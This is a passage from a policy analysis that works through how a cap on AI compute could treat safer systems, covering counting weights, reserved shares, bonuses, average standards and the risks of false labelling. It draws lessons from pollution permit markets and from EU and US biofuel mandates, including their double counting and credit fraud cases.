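where x is ordinary compute and y is safer compute. At half weight, 80 ordinary and 40 safer units fill the cap, because 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 100. Each safer unit takes the place of half an ordinary one.

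A bonus is more generous than an exemption. Each safer unit needs no permit and also allows k ordinary units above the cap, so x can rise to 100 + k × y. If k is 0.2, 50 safer units allow 10 extra ordinary units, which raises the limit on ordinary units to 110. This is the same as giving safer units a counting weight of −0.2.

Suppose a safer unit carries r times the risk of an ordinary unit, and that risks add up. If developers use the whole cap, x equals 100 − w × y, so the total risk is

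x + r × y = 100 + (r − w) × y

Total risk falls below 100 only if the weight is larger than the relative risk. An exemption has a weight of zero, so it can't lower the total while the cap binds. Under the bonus, even harmless systems increase risk, because they allow more ordinary systems. The bonus makes sense only for systems that reduce the danger from other systems, such as a program that repairs software flaws before attackers find them.

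| Device | Example | Total compute | Risk if a safer unit has a quarter of ordinary risk | Risk if "safer" units are actually ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cap | 100 ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full exemption | 100 ordinary, 100 safer | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Reserved share of 20 | 80 ordinary, 20 safer | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Half weight | 80 ordinary, 40 safer | 120 | 90 | 120 |
| Bonus of 0.2 | 110 ordinary, 50 safer | 160 | 122.5 | 160 |

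The reserved share is the safest choice if the regulator might have misjudged the class, because the total can't exceed 100 units. But it gives developers no reason to build a 21st safer unit. Unlike a counting weight, it also splits the permits into two markets, and the smaller one could have very few buyers. The Cato Institute notes in an article on air pollution that separate submarkets like this can be open to manipulation. If a typical model uses 10 units, two models would fill the reserve, and a single company could buy all 20 permits to keep its rivals out.

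A multiplier weakens a reserved share. If each safer unit counts as two toward the 20, 10 safer units meet the requirement, and the other 10 permits can go to ordinary systems. The country ends up with 90 ordinary and 10 safer units, and the risk is 92.5 instead of 85.

### Setting the weight

Economists who study pollution markets call counting weights trading ratios. Holland and Yates (2014), in *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets*, explain that if a regulator knew every firm's costs, it should set the weights in proportion to the harm that one more unit from each source would do. A safer AI system with a quarter of the ordinary risk would then count as a quarter of an ordinary system. Total risk would stay at 100 regardless of the mix, and a country that wanted less risk would lower the cap instead of raising the weight.

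In practice, regulators have to guess those costs, so a cap may turn out too tight or too loose. Holland and Yates show that a regulator can correct some of this error by giving a lower weight to sources that expand when permits are expensive, so that total pollution can rise when the cap would otherwise be too tight. The gains they calculated for a global carbon market and for nitrogen pollution in several American rivers ranged from substantial to trivial.

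Weights can make society worse off even when they match the harm exactly. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, used data from a major American trading programme that treated every ton of pollution alike. They estimated that weighting by harm would have reduced overall welfare, because cutting pollution appears to have cost more than expected. A charge weighted by harm would have done better than weighted permits.

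Scientists can model where air pollution goes and whom it affects, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a safer AI system has 20 or 30 percent of the ordinary risk. So a few rough weights would probably be more sensible than dozens of precise ones.

### Average standards

Some rules limit an average instead of a total. Suppose an ordinary system has a risk score of 120, a safer system has a score of zero, and a developer's average may not exceed 100. If s is the share of systems that are safer, the developer needs

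120 × (1 − s) = 100

which gives s = 1/6, or 16.7 percent. One safer system balances five ordinary ones.

With a multiplier of two, each safer system counts as two systems in the average. The condition becomes

120 × (1 − s) / (1 − s + 2s) = 100

so 120 − 120s = 100 + 100s, and s = 1/11, or 9.1 percent. For example, a developer with ten ordinary systems and one safer system has a total score of 1,200. The regulator divides this by 12 and gets 100, but there are only 11 real systems, so the true average is 109.1. The regulator would have to lower the limit to 85.7 to keep requiring one safer system for every five ordinary ones.

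Gillingham (2021), in *Designing Fuel-Economy Standards in Light of Electric Vehicles*, finds a similar effect in a model of the car market. Counting each electric car more than once, or treating it as emissions-free when power stations burn fuel to charge it, can weaken the standard and thereby reduce electric cars' market share. Gillingham also considers a separate backstop standard for conventional cars, which would keep manufacturers from neglecting cheap improvements to petrol engines. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum score for every ordinary system, no matter how many safer ones its developer builds.

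An average standard does not limit the total number of systems. A developer can comply with 6 systems or 600, and each new safer system allows five more ordinary ones. Holland, Hughes and Knittel show in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* that limiting the average carbon content of fuel reduces production of high-carbon fuel but increases production of low-carbon fuel, so total emissions could rise. In most of their simulations of an American standard, emissions fell, but at an average cost of $307 to $2,272 per metric ton of carbon dioxide.

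The regulator must also weight the average by size, or a developer could balance ten huge models with two tiny safer ones that nobody uses. If the regulator weights each system by its compute, a developer with ten ordinary models of 10 units each would need 20 units of compute in safer systems.

Bornstein and Bedi also distinguish a cap from a credit programme, in which companies earn credits for staying below a baseline and the total can grow as new companies join. But their proposal for AI also lacks a fixed total. A company's allowance would be its output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an "assistance factor", so a company that doubled its output would get twice the allowance. To make this a cap, the regulator would have to scale down every company's allowance to fit a national limit.

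### What a false label is worth

A developer that relabels an ordinary model as safer saves as much as one that builds a safer model. At half weight, that saving is $250 million for 10 units. It is proportional to 1 − w, where w is the weight, so a full exemption raises it to $500 million and the bonus weight of −0.2 raises it to $600 million. Under a reserved share, the saving depends on the difference between the two permit prices. If reserved permits sold for $35 million, relabelling 10 units would save $150 million. Under the average standard, one false label covers five ordinary systems, or ten with a multiplier of two.

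Relabelling also increases the amount of ordinary compute. At half weight, a relabelled 10-unit model frees 5 permits, which other developers can use. The country has 105 units of ordinary compute, although its records show it exactly at its cap of 100. The total is 110 with an exemption and 112 with the bonus.

Developers profit most from false claims when permits are most expensive, so a tight cap needs better enforcement than a loose one. If inspectors caught one false claim in ten and made the developer buy the missing permits, the fine would have to exceed $2.25 billion to make a 10-unit false claim at half weight unprofitable on average.

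### How support for clean power can help the dirtiest plants

Support for the safer class can also have an unwelcome effect even when everyone follows the rules. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2009) showed in *Green Serves the Dirtiest* that when a government adds a minimum share for renewable power to an electricity market with a cap on carbon emissions, the most polluting plants produce more.

More renewable power lowers the price other power stations receive for electricity. At that price they would all produce less, and emissions would fall below the cap. This would leave spare permits, so the permit price drops until emissions return to the cap. Plants that need many permits per unit of electricity benefit most from the drop, and the dirtiest save more on permits than they lose in revenue.

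A plant gains overall if its emissions per unit of electricity are higher than

fall in electricity price / fall in permit price

Suppose the electricity price falls by €6 per megawatt-hour and the permit price falls by €12 per tonne. For a plant that emits 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the two changes cancel out. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes saves €4.80 on permits but loses €6 in revenue, so it cuts production. A coal plant that emits 1.1 tonnes saves €13.20 on permits and loses the same €6, so it increases production.

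Böhringer and Rosendahl estimated the size of the effect by simulating the German market with a cap 25 percent below expected emissions. The cap alone brought renewables to 13 percent of production. When the government also required 23 percent renewables, the permit price fell from €20 to €8 a tonne. Production from lignite, the dirtiest fuel, rose by 17 percent, while production from gas almost halved. Lignite production was still 31 percent lower than without any climate policy.

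Total emissions didn't change, but the cost of meeting the cap doubled from about €1.1 billion to €2.2 billion. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2011) also found substantial extra costs in a later simulation of the European Union's power sector. The extra spending doesn't lower emissions, though it may have other benefits, such as better renewable technology.

The result holds only if the cap is fixed and low enough to limit emissions, power companies compete, and some plants emit more per unit of electricity than others. If the cap also covers factories, the spare permits may go to them instead of to the dirtiest power stations. The result can also fail if the government cuts electricity taxes so much that demand surges.

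#### Tightening the cap at the same time

A tighter cap has the opposite effect. In the German simulation, lignite production fell as the emission limit became stricter. A government can therefore prevent the rebound by withdrawing permits as clean production expands.

The fictional country could do the same. Suppose a new rule makes developers replace 20 units of ordinary compute with 20 safer units that count at half weight. The remaining 80 ordinary units and the 20 safer ones need only 90 permits. If the government leaves the cap at 100, developers will use the 10 spare permits to bring ordinary compute back up to 90. Cancelling those permits keeps it at 80.

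Efficiency gains can also create spare permits. According to *Counter-intuitive behaviour of energy system models under CO2 caps and prices* (2018), an efficiency gain under a fixed cap can lead cheap high-emission technology to replace cleaner technology, so the government may need to adjust the cap. More efficient AI training could similarly free permits for riskier systems.

### Whether the result carries over to AI

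If a government promotes safer AI without changing the number of permits, permits will probably become cheaper. Under a cap on compute, all ordinary compute needs the same number of permits per unit, so the lower price most helps developers that use a lot of compute per dollar of sales, and their systems are not necessarily the most dangerous.

Suppose competition from safer systems costs ordinary developers $30 million for every $200 million of sales, while the permit price falls from $50 million to $30 million. A developer that needs one permit for every $200 million of sales saves $20 million, leaving it $10 million worse off. One that needs three permits saves $60 million, leaving it $30 million better off. The second developer may be training a giant general-purpose model, which could well be more dangerous than the first developer's model. But the developer of a small, efficient model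 that helps design viruses would need few permits and so benefit little from the lower price. If the cap measured risk instead of compute, the most dangerous systems would need the most permits, and the German result would apply much more directly.

A reserved share of permits mostly avoids the problem, because it reduces the number available to ordinary systems from 100 to 80. A rule that a fifth of all AI services sold must come from safer systems wouldn't reduce that number. If added to an unchanged cap, such a rule would be more like the renewable requirement than a reserved share is.

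The assumption of competition is also weaker for AI because only a few companies train the largest models. One of them might buy up cheap permits and leave them unused to hold back a rival.

### Whether AI risks add up

The calculations so far have assumed that ten units of compute carry ten times the risk of one. A counting weight requires a slightly less strict assumption, which Holland and Yates describe as harm that depends on a weighted sum of all emissions, so that any two mixes with the same sum do the same harm. Carbon dioxide fits this description well, but AI fits it only for some dangers.

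Harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, probably come close to adding up across systems. Small independent chances of disaster also nearly add up. If ten systems each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 9.6 percent, and with five systems it is about half that. But if each has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 89 percent with ten systems and 67 percent with five.

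If the danger comes mainly from the most capable system, the total may hardly matter. Developers could use 100 permits to train ten models of 10 units each or one model of 100. If "safer" models count at half weight, the same permits would cover a single safer model of 200 units, but a design that was safe at 10 units might not be safe at 200.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the risk of losing control of AI. The danger in each month depends on how capable a company's best AI is, how fast it is improving and how much researchers have learned about safety, not on the number of systems. In the main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three, which makes an average month then 15 times as dangerous as an average earlier one. The difference per unit of compute is smaller because compute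 also grows quickly, but a unit used in the last three months still carries about six times the danger of one used before, so a fixed weight can't be right throughout.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and several come from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk. Gan also does not settle whether more companies mean more danger, and tries two versions of the model. In the first, the companies share a fixed amount of danger for a given research effort, and more competitors make each company race harder. In the second, each company adds its own danger. Companies may then slow down as competitors join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

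Slowing development doesn't reduce every kind of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of using a system, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much capability increases. If a cap makes companies take longer to reach the same capability, people spend more months exposed to the existing systems. The delay helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time.

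#### Credit for safety research

Safety research is especially hard to account for in a sum, because its findings can make all later systems safer. Suppose a project reduces the danger of every later system by 10 percent. It removes 10 units of risk if the ordinary systems still to be trained carry 100 units, but only 1 if they carry 10, so no fixed bonus would be right in both cases.

The effect of a reserved share for safety research also depends on what developers give up to fill it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from research that makes AI more capable. If the compute comes from customers, companies reach dangerous capabilities on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers get more time, but better services reach customers later.

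In the main scenario, taking the compute from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on how much customers are allowed to lose. If they can lose more, taking compute from capability research as well involves less sacrifice.

A reserved share isn't a good substitute for a limit on speed, at least in Gan's model of competing companies. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would lower the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on capability research would lower it to 4.1 percent. Both results depend on the scenario's assumption about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

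### Matching the device to the goal

| Goal | Device | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Free harmless systems from the cost of permits | Full exemption | They carry almost no risk and are hard to convert |
| Guarantee less ordinary compute | Reserved share | The government accepts that some permits may go unused |
| Encourage safer systems while allowing more total compute | Counting weight | The weight is higher than their relative risk |
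| Encourage systems that protect against other AI | Bonus | Each unit removes more risk than the extra ordinary compute adds |
| Improve the mix in a growing industry | Average standard, weighted by compute | Growth in the total is acceptable |
| Help a new safer technology get started | Temporary multiplier | The regulator tightens the limit to compensate |
| Prevent a single catastrophic system | Ceiling on each system, or a ban | Regulators can identify what makes a system too dangerous |

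A regulator can also combine these methods to limit the harm from a mistake. The fictional country could give the half weight only to the first 40 safer units each year and count the rest in full. If the safer class turned out to be no safer, the country would have at most 120 units of ordinary compute, compared with 200 under an unlimited half weight. It could also limit each model to 10 units, so that no developer could put the whole national allowance into one system.

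## Checking the design against the record of biofuel mandates

Governments have applied nearly all the devices in the previous section to biofuels, often at the same time. Biofuels are liquid fuels made from plants, animal fats or organic waste, and suppliers usually blend them into petrol and diesel. The European Union (EU) uses a target, a multiplier, sub-targets, limits and an exemption for certified producers. The United States relies on sub-targets and tradable credits.

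These laws differ from a tiered cap because they set a minimum for the better fuels but don't limit how much petrol and diesel people burn. Even the European limits on less desirable biofuels apply only to what a country may count toward its target. The European Commission explains that countries can still use and import fuel above those limits.

### Indirect land-use change

Suppose a farmer who used to sell rapeseed oil to a margarine factory now sells it to a biodiesel plant. The factory replaces it with palm oil from abroad, and a grower there clears forest to plant more palms. The clearing releases carbon, perhaps more than the biodiesel saves. An inspector who visited only the farm and the biodiesel plant would miss these emissions.

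This is called indirect land-use change. Nobody can trace a particular clearing to a particular tank of fuel, so researchers estimate the effect with models. The EU's official formula for a biofuel's emissions savings leaves it out. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s support for sustainable biofuels in transport* (2023) describes a check of 16 batches of biofuel recorded in a German database. When estimated emissions from land-use change were included, only 10 achieved the required emissions saving of 50 percent.

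Counting emissions from land-use change also makes a large difference for the EU as a whole. By 2020 suppliers had cut emissions per unit of energy in transport fuel by 5.5 percent from the 2010 level, close to the 6 percent target. With land-use change included, the reduction was only 3.3 percent.

### Four rounds of European rules

| Law | Main target | Help for better fuels | Limits on what counts |
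|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% of road and rail energy by 2020 | Fuels from waste, residues and inedible plants count twice | None on food crops |
| 2015 | Unchanged | Listed fuels count twice; sub-target of 0.5 percentage points, which countries may lower | Food-crop fuels: 7% |
| 2018 | 14% by 2030 | Listed fuels count twice; sub-target rising to 3.5% | Food-crop fuels: one point above each country's 2020 share, up to 7%; used cooking oil and animal fats: 1.7%; high-risk crops: zero by the end of 2030 |
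| 2023 | 29% of all transport energy by 2030, or a 14.5% cut in emissions per unit of energy | Listed fuels count twice; combined sub-target of 5.5% for advanced biofuels and hydrogen-based fuels | Same as in 2018 |

The Commission drafts these laws, but the European Parliament and the member states decide what goes into them. The Commission's draft of the 2015 law limited food-crop fuels to 5 percent, about their share in 2011, and counted fuels that need new technology four times. The legislators raised the limit to 7 percent and counted every listed fuel twice.

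The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1513* (2015) also included safeguards against cheating. It excluded material that had been deliberately modified or contaminated to qualify as waste. Governments had to encourage systems that traced fuel back to its ingredients and try to prevent companies from claiming the same consignment more than once.

In its draft of the 2018 law, the Commission proposed abolishing nearly all the multipliers and setting a target of 6.8 percent, which food-crop fuels could not count toward. The legislators kept the multipliers, let food-crop fuels count and raised the target to 14 percent. They limited used cooking oil and animal fats to 1.7 percent because supplies were scarce and fraud was a risk. The European Court of Auditors found no explanation for the 1.7 percent figure in the Commission's proposal or the study behind it.

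Before the 2023 law, the Commission tried again to remove the multipliers, arguing that an emissions target made them unnecessary because each fuel would earn credit for the emissions it saved. This is close to the harm-based weights that economists recommend, although the calculation still omits indirect land-use change. The final law lets each country choose between the emissions target and an energy target, and it keeps the multipliers.

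The new 5.5 percent sub-target can be met with only 2.75 percent of real energy because advanced biofuels and hydrogen-based fuels both count double, according to *Transport targets in the Renewable Energy Directive* (2023), a fact sheet from the campaign group Transport & Environment. Hydrogen-based fuels must provide at least 1 of the 5.5 points, which leaves up to 4.5 for advanced biofuels, or 2.25 percent in real energy. Advanced biofuels used in ships and planes get an extra multiplier of 1.2. If all of them were used there, each unit would count as 2.4 units, and their real share would fall to about 1.9 percent.

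The 2023 law also loosened the limit on used cooking oil and animal fat, while keeping it at 1.7 percent. The limit had been a share of the energy used in road and rail transport, and the law added shipping and aviation to that total. Suzan (2024), in *The advanced and waste biofuels paradox*, a report for the same campaign group, calculates that this change allows about 20 percent more used cooking oil and animal fat.

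### High-risk crops and certified exceptions

Some crops are much more likely than others to displace forests. The European Union's *Specific rules for biofuels, bioliquids and biomass fuels*, part of the 2018 law, let each country count no more fuel from high-risk crops than it had used in 2019. That limit shrinks from the end of 2023 and must reach zero by the end of 2030.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/807* (2019) contains the test for a high-risk crop. The crop's area worldwide must have grown since 2008 by more than 1 percent a year and more than 100,000 hectares a year. In addition, more than 10 percent of the growth must have been into land that stores a lot of carbon, according to the formula

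weighted share = (f + 2.6 × p) / productivity factor

where f is the share of growth into forest and p the share into wetlands and peatland. Peatland gets extra weight because draining it releases so much carbon. The productivity factor favours crops that produce more energy per hectare.

For palm oil, f was 45 percent, p was 23 percent and the productivity factor was 2.5, so the weighted share was about 42 percent. Soybeans had a share of 8 percent and a factor of 1, which kept them just below the threshold, although soybean area was growing by more than four times as many hectares a year as palm oil area. New data could therefore change the classification. In January 2026 the Commission published updated figures and a draft amendment to the regulation.

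The test uses worldwide averages, so a careful palm grower gets the same classification as one who burns down a forest. The exemption for certified low-risk fuel is meant for the careful grower, but it covers only the extra crop that results from a new measure, such as better farming methods or planting on unused land.

Suppose a plantation's past yields and the usual rate of improvement imply a harvest of 3.1 tonnes of oil per hectare this year. If new irrigation raises the harvest to 3.6 tonnes, the grower can certify the extra 0.5 tonnes per hectare as low-risk, but the other 3.1 tonnes remain high-risk.

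The grower must also show that the irrigation was worthwhile, or possible at all, only because the fuel would count toward EU targets. This condition doesn't apply to abandoned or severely degraded land, or to independent farmers with less than 2 hectares. An outside auditor checks the evidence, and the measure can be no more than ten years old when the fuel is certified. The rule avoids rewarding growers for oil they would have produced anyway, but the auditor has to judge what a farmer would have done under a different law, and a grower with a good accountant can probably make many investments look unprofitable without the certificate.

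### The list of ingredients

Annex IX of the EU directive lists the raw materials, or feedstocks, whose fuel counts double. Part A is mainly for materials that need newer technology, such as straw, algae, manure and the organic part of household waste. Part B is for materials that established technology can process, and it originally listed just used cooking oil and certain animal fats. Only Part A fuels count toward the advanced sub-target, and only Part B fuels are subject to the 1.7 percent limit.

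The Commission can add feedstocks to the list but can't remove them. This protects a company that has built a plant to process a listed material, but it also means the Commission can't correct a bad entry without new legislation. The list started with 17 entries in Part A and 2 in Part B, and Suzan reports that Part A has since gained 5 entries and Part B has gained 4.

Some of the newly added feedstocks are crops, including those grown on severely degraded land or between two main harvests. They belong to Part A if the fuel goes into aircraft and to Part B if it goes into cars or ships. The environmental effect of growing the crop is the same either way. Suzan attributes the distinction to intense lobbying by fuel suppliers and the aviation industry.

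Vague entries have also led to inconsistency between countries. Part A includes the organic part of industrial waste that is unfit for food or animal feed, and national authorities decide what that covers. The European Court of Auditors found that countries classified brown grease, starch slurry and a by-product of palm oil refining differently. Germany publishes its list of approved materials, while Finland keeps its list confidential to protect competition between suppliers.

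Use of fuel from industrial waste rose by 60 percent in the EU between 2021 and 2022, and by 160 percent in Spain. Companies may have found more waste or relabelled other materials to fit a broad category, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

Clearer definitions would hurt some producers too. In December 2022 the Commission proposed adding brown grease and starch slurry to Part B, although some countries had been treating them as Part A. If a producer had invested on that basis, its fuel would no longer count toward the advanced sub-target and would become subject to the 1.7 percent limit.

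### Real fuel and counted fuel

Suppose a country reports reaching its 14 percent target, with half of the 14 points coming from double-counted fuel. The 7 points from ordinary renewable energy are real, but the other 7 represent only 3.5 percent of transport energy. The real share is therefore 10.5 percent, and petrol and diesel supply the missing 3.5 percent.

Similarly, the EU's official renewable share in 2020 was 10.2 percent, just above its first target of 10 percent. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the share was 7.5 percent without multipliers, which included counting renewable electricity in road vehicles five times. The auditors accepted that double counting could encourage advanced biofuels but concluded that "it disguises some fossil fuels as renewables". They criticised the Commission for not showing the effect openly.

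Even with the multipliers, 15 of the 27 member states missed the target. The target was legally binding, but by May 2023 the Commission had not started proceedings against any of those states.

By 2022, listed fuels made up about 40 percent of the biofuel used in the EU but almost 60 percent of biofuels' contribution to the target, because they count double. Of every 100 units of biofuel, the 40 listed units count as 80 and the other 60 count once, so listed fuels provide 80 of 140 counted units, or 57 percent. According to Suzan, biofuels supplied 6.6 percent of transport energy that year and counted as about 8.8 percent, though the limit on Part B fuels makes the second number uncertain.

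The official data also had simpler faults. Three countries reported no Part B fuel in the database for the renewable target, but did report fuel from used cooking oil and animal fats under a separate fuel-quality law. The Commission did not compare the two databases, so the contradictions went unnoticed until the auditors found them.

### The dispute over double counting

Producers of waste-based fuels say the multiplier worked. In an interview with S&P Global (2023), Angel Alvarez Alberdi of the European Waste-based & Advanced Biofuels Association called double counting "a very good promotion mechanism". Six of the association's members had invested about €750 million in the previous year, although legislators kept revising the rules.

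As the industry had hoped, listed fuels grew from 7 percent of biofuels in 2011 to almost 40 percent in 2022, a thirteenfold increase in volume, and use of food-crop fuels fell to its lowest level since 2013. Double counting probably explains part of the growth, but not necessarily all of it, because the limit on food-crop fuels was introduced during the same period and several countries set their own sub-targets for advanced fuels.

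Most of the growth was also in fuels that needed the least help. In 2022 about 60 percent of the listed fuel came from Part B, mainly used cooking oil. Suppliers earned the same double credit for fuel from used cooking oil as for fuel from straw, which is much harder to make. The Commission's rejected multiplier of four for Part A would have given straw fuel more credit.

Producers of straw-based fuels have struggled. One large plant in Romania, built with EU support, was running below capacity six months after it opened, and its owner wrote down its value by €227 million. Four of five advanced biofuel projects that won money from an EU innovation programme in 2012 later withdrew. The European Court of Auditors reported that plants for advanced biofuels could make around a billion litres a year, in a market that used 319 billion litres of petrol and diesel. The plants' owners had faced high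 costs and technical problems, and a multiplier doesn't help if a plant can't produce the fuel.

The crop-fuel industry objects to double counting for other reasons. UFOP, a German association that promotes oilseed and protein crops, calls it a central incentive to fraud. UFOP's members also compete with waste-based fuels, so they gain when a litre of waste-based fuel no longer counts as two.

Campaigners doubt that many of the listed fuels are clean. Suzan notes that furniture and board makers already use sawdust and the chemical industry uses crude glycerine, both listed materials. If fuel producers outbid them, these industries may switch to something worse. Indirect land-use change works by the same mechanism, but here it starts with waste.

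Transport & Environment objected to double counting but recommended keeping it alongside a smaller sub-target of 3.5 percent for advanced biofuels. That makes sense if clean ingredients are scarce, because double counting halves the amount of fuel that suppliers must find.

### Fraud and suspicion in Europe

Double counting can make waste more valuable than the fresh product. A litre of biodiesel from used cooking oil can replace two litres of crop biodiesel in a supplier's obligation. Used cooking oil reached €1,400 a tonne in February 2022, almost double its price two years earlier, and has sometimes cost more than fresh oil. At such times, a trader could make money by mixing fresh palm oil into the used oil.

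Inspectors can't easily detect fresh vegetable oil sold as used oil. Radiocarbon tests can distinguish plant-based fuel from fossil fuel, but not fresh vegetable oil from used, because both come from plants. The European Court of Auditors cites a study that found that it is difficult to confirm that imported oil is waste.

Trade figures give reason to suspect that some imported used cooking oil is fake. French biofuel plants used 172,979 tonnes of used cooking oil in 2022, while a 2016 estimate put the amount available in France at 100,000 tonnes a year. The share collected in France fell from 56 percent in 2014 to 14 percent in 2022. These figures show that the industry depends on imports, but they don't establish that the imports were fake. Stronger evidence would be a country exporting more used oil than its kitchens could produce. Indonesia restricted exports of palm oil waste in January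 2025, after officials became concerned that exporters were mixing ordinary palm oil into the waste.

The auditors call the risk of fraud with used cooking oil "proven", citing the EU's anti-fraud office and the French national auditors. They also write that cases of fraud have been confirmed for advanced biofuels, but the two sources they cite describe suspected mislabelling and the opening of an investigation into Chinese fuel. In February 2025 the EU imposed duties of 10 to 35.6 percent on Chinese biodiesel because it was being sold at unfairly low prices. The duties don't establish that anybody lied about the ingredients.

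#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Germany has decided to end double counting. In April 2026 its parliament passed a law that raises the required cut in fuel emissions from 12 percent to 17.5 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2040, according to dpa-AFX's *Verkehr soll Klima schrittweise weniger belasten*. The law also allows inspectors to visit fuel producers. Hydrogen Fuel News' *Green Hydrogen Quotas Drive Germany’s Transport Fuel Shift* (2026) describes an earlier draft under which a plant that refused inspectors would earn no credit from 2027.

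In *Bundestag setzt Leitplanken für Klimaschutz im Verkehr und gegen Betrug im Biokraftstoffmarkt*, UFOP welcomed the law, which ends double counting retroactively from January 1, 2026. UFOP's members also gain because the limit on crop fuels rises from 4.4 to 5.8 percent by 2033.

A month before the vote, the biogas industry group Biogasrat+ (2026) had asked parliament to keep double counting for advanced fuels made in Europe, arguing that producers needed certainty to plan and invest. A retroactive change does seem hard on a company that bought fuel in January expecting it to count twice. Finland took an easier approach by setting its own sub-target for advanced biofuels without double counting from the start.

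The EU's main measure against fraud is a database meant to trace each consignment from the origin of its raw material to the fuel market. The 2018 law called for it, and the auditors expected it to be running by the end of 2023, but the European Commission did not launch it until November 2024. It covers about 31,000 certified companies. By May 2026 some were still not using it systematically, and the Commission was discussing with member states when to make it fully mandatory.

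### The American Renewable Fuel Standard

The United States favoured better fuels in a different way, by setting minimum volumes for them. Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. The expanded standard called for 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2022. At least 21 billion gallons had to be advanced fuels, which must cut emissions by at least half compared with petrol or diesel. Of those, 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic fuels, made from materials such as wood, grasses and straw, with emissions at least 60 percent lower. Corn ethanol could supply most of the other 20 billion gallons.

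These categories are nested, so a gallon of cellulosic fuel counts once toward each of the cellulosic, advanced and total requirements. The law adjusts for the energy in different fuels, but it doesn't give cellulosic fuel a bonus like the European one. Producers of cellulosic fuel earn more because fewer credits can meet the narrower requirement.

The credits are called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs). A producer creates them when it makes or imports a batch of fuel. Refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must hand in enough RINs to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. A refiner that doesn't blend enough biofuel can buy credits from one that blends more.

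#### The missing cellulosic fuel

Congress set the cellulosic targets before anyone made the fuel in commercial quantities. The law requires the EPA to lower a year's target when it expects production to fall short, and the agency has done so every year.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law, million gallons | EPA's reduced target, million gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 (later overturned) |
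| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 |

Even the reduced targets were too high at first. Producers created credits for only about 20,000 gallons in 2012. In January 2013 a federal appeals court overturned the 2012 target because the EPA had chosen an optimistic forecast to encourage the industry. The judges pointed out that the refiners who had to buy the fuel could do nothing to get it produced.

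Much of the later growth came from the EPA's decision in 2014 to begin accepting gas from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic fuel when it powered vehicles. This gas has since provided more than 90 percent of cellulosic credits. Powering vehicles may well be a good use of landfill gas, but Congress had in mind liquid fuel made from grass and wood.

#### Convictions for fake credits

Prosecutors have proved several large biofuel credit frauds in American courts. In 2012 a jury convicted Rodney Hailey, the owner of a Maryland company called Clean Green Fuel. He had sold about 35 million credits for $9 million without making any biodiesel. A judge sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison, and the refiners that had bought his credits had to replace them.

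Managers at E-Biofuels, a company in Indiana, bought biodiesel on which somebody had already claimed credits, then sold it as new fuel with a second, invalid set. Because the fuel was real, an inspector who checked only that the tanks were full could easily miss this double claiming.

In the largest case, the owners of Washakie Renewable Energy in Utah and a California businessman, Lev Dermen, claimed more than $1 billion in tax credits for biodiesel. They shipped fuel out of the country and back to create convincing transport records. In 2023 a judge sentenced Dermen to 40 years in prison.

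The EPA confirmed in 2024 that it was auditing the supply chains of some renewable fuel producers amid concern that imported used cooking oil contained fresh palm oil. Fraud remains a suspicion, since the audits alone do not establish that it occurred.

American policy has since turned against imported ingredients in general. In June 2025 the EPA proposed giving only half the usual credits to imported biofuel and to fuel made in the United States from foreign ingredients. A tax law passed that July limits the federal clean fuel credit to fuel made with ingredients from the United States, Canada or Mexico, starting in 2026. It also removes indirect land-use change from the emissions calculation for that credit, which lowers the emissions counted for crop fuels.

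Regulators can check whether oil was imported more easily than they can trace its history. But these rules treat genuine used cooking oil from abroad worse than American soybean oil, which may affect land use more. Like the chip export rule that favoured trusted buyers, they use a country or company as a rough proxy for the product's risk.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

In Europe, giving every listed fuel the same multiplier mostly rewarded the one that was easiest to make. Similarly, a half weight for the whole safer class could mainly benefit narrow AI systems that developers were planning to build anyway. Systems with quantitative guarantees would get the same discount despite being much harder to build. If the fictional country wants more systems with such guarantees, it should reserve some permits for them.

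The design might reserve a class that nobody can supply, as the American mandate did, but this does less harm under a cap. When cellulosic fuel didn't appear, the EPA had to lower the requirement or make refiners pay for missing it. Under a cap, the reserved permits would go unused. The greater danger is that developers would ask the regulator to widen the definition of the reserved class, as the EPA did when it counted landfill gas as cellulosic fuel.

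An AI regulator also needs the power to remove entries from its list. Biofuel producers have a reasonable case for permanent entries because a refinery takes years to build and decades to pay off. AI models have much shorter commercial lives, so removal would cost developers less. Removal is also more urgent for AI than for biofuels, because a harmless model can become dangerous once it gains access to tools.

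Distillation can cause a problem much like indirect land-use change. Demand for harmless narrow tools can encourage someone to train more of the large models they learn from, possibly in a country without a cap. An inspector at the tool's developer would find nothing wrong, just as an inspector at the biodiesel plant would find nothing wrong there. The regulator could count part of the larger model's compute against the tool, but it would have to estimate how much. The European experience suggests that developers and critics would argue over that estimate for years.

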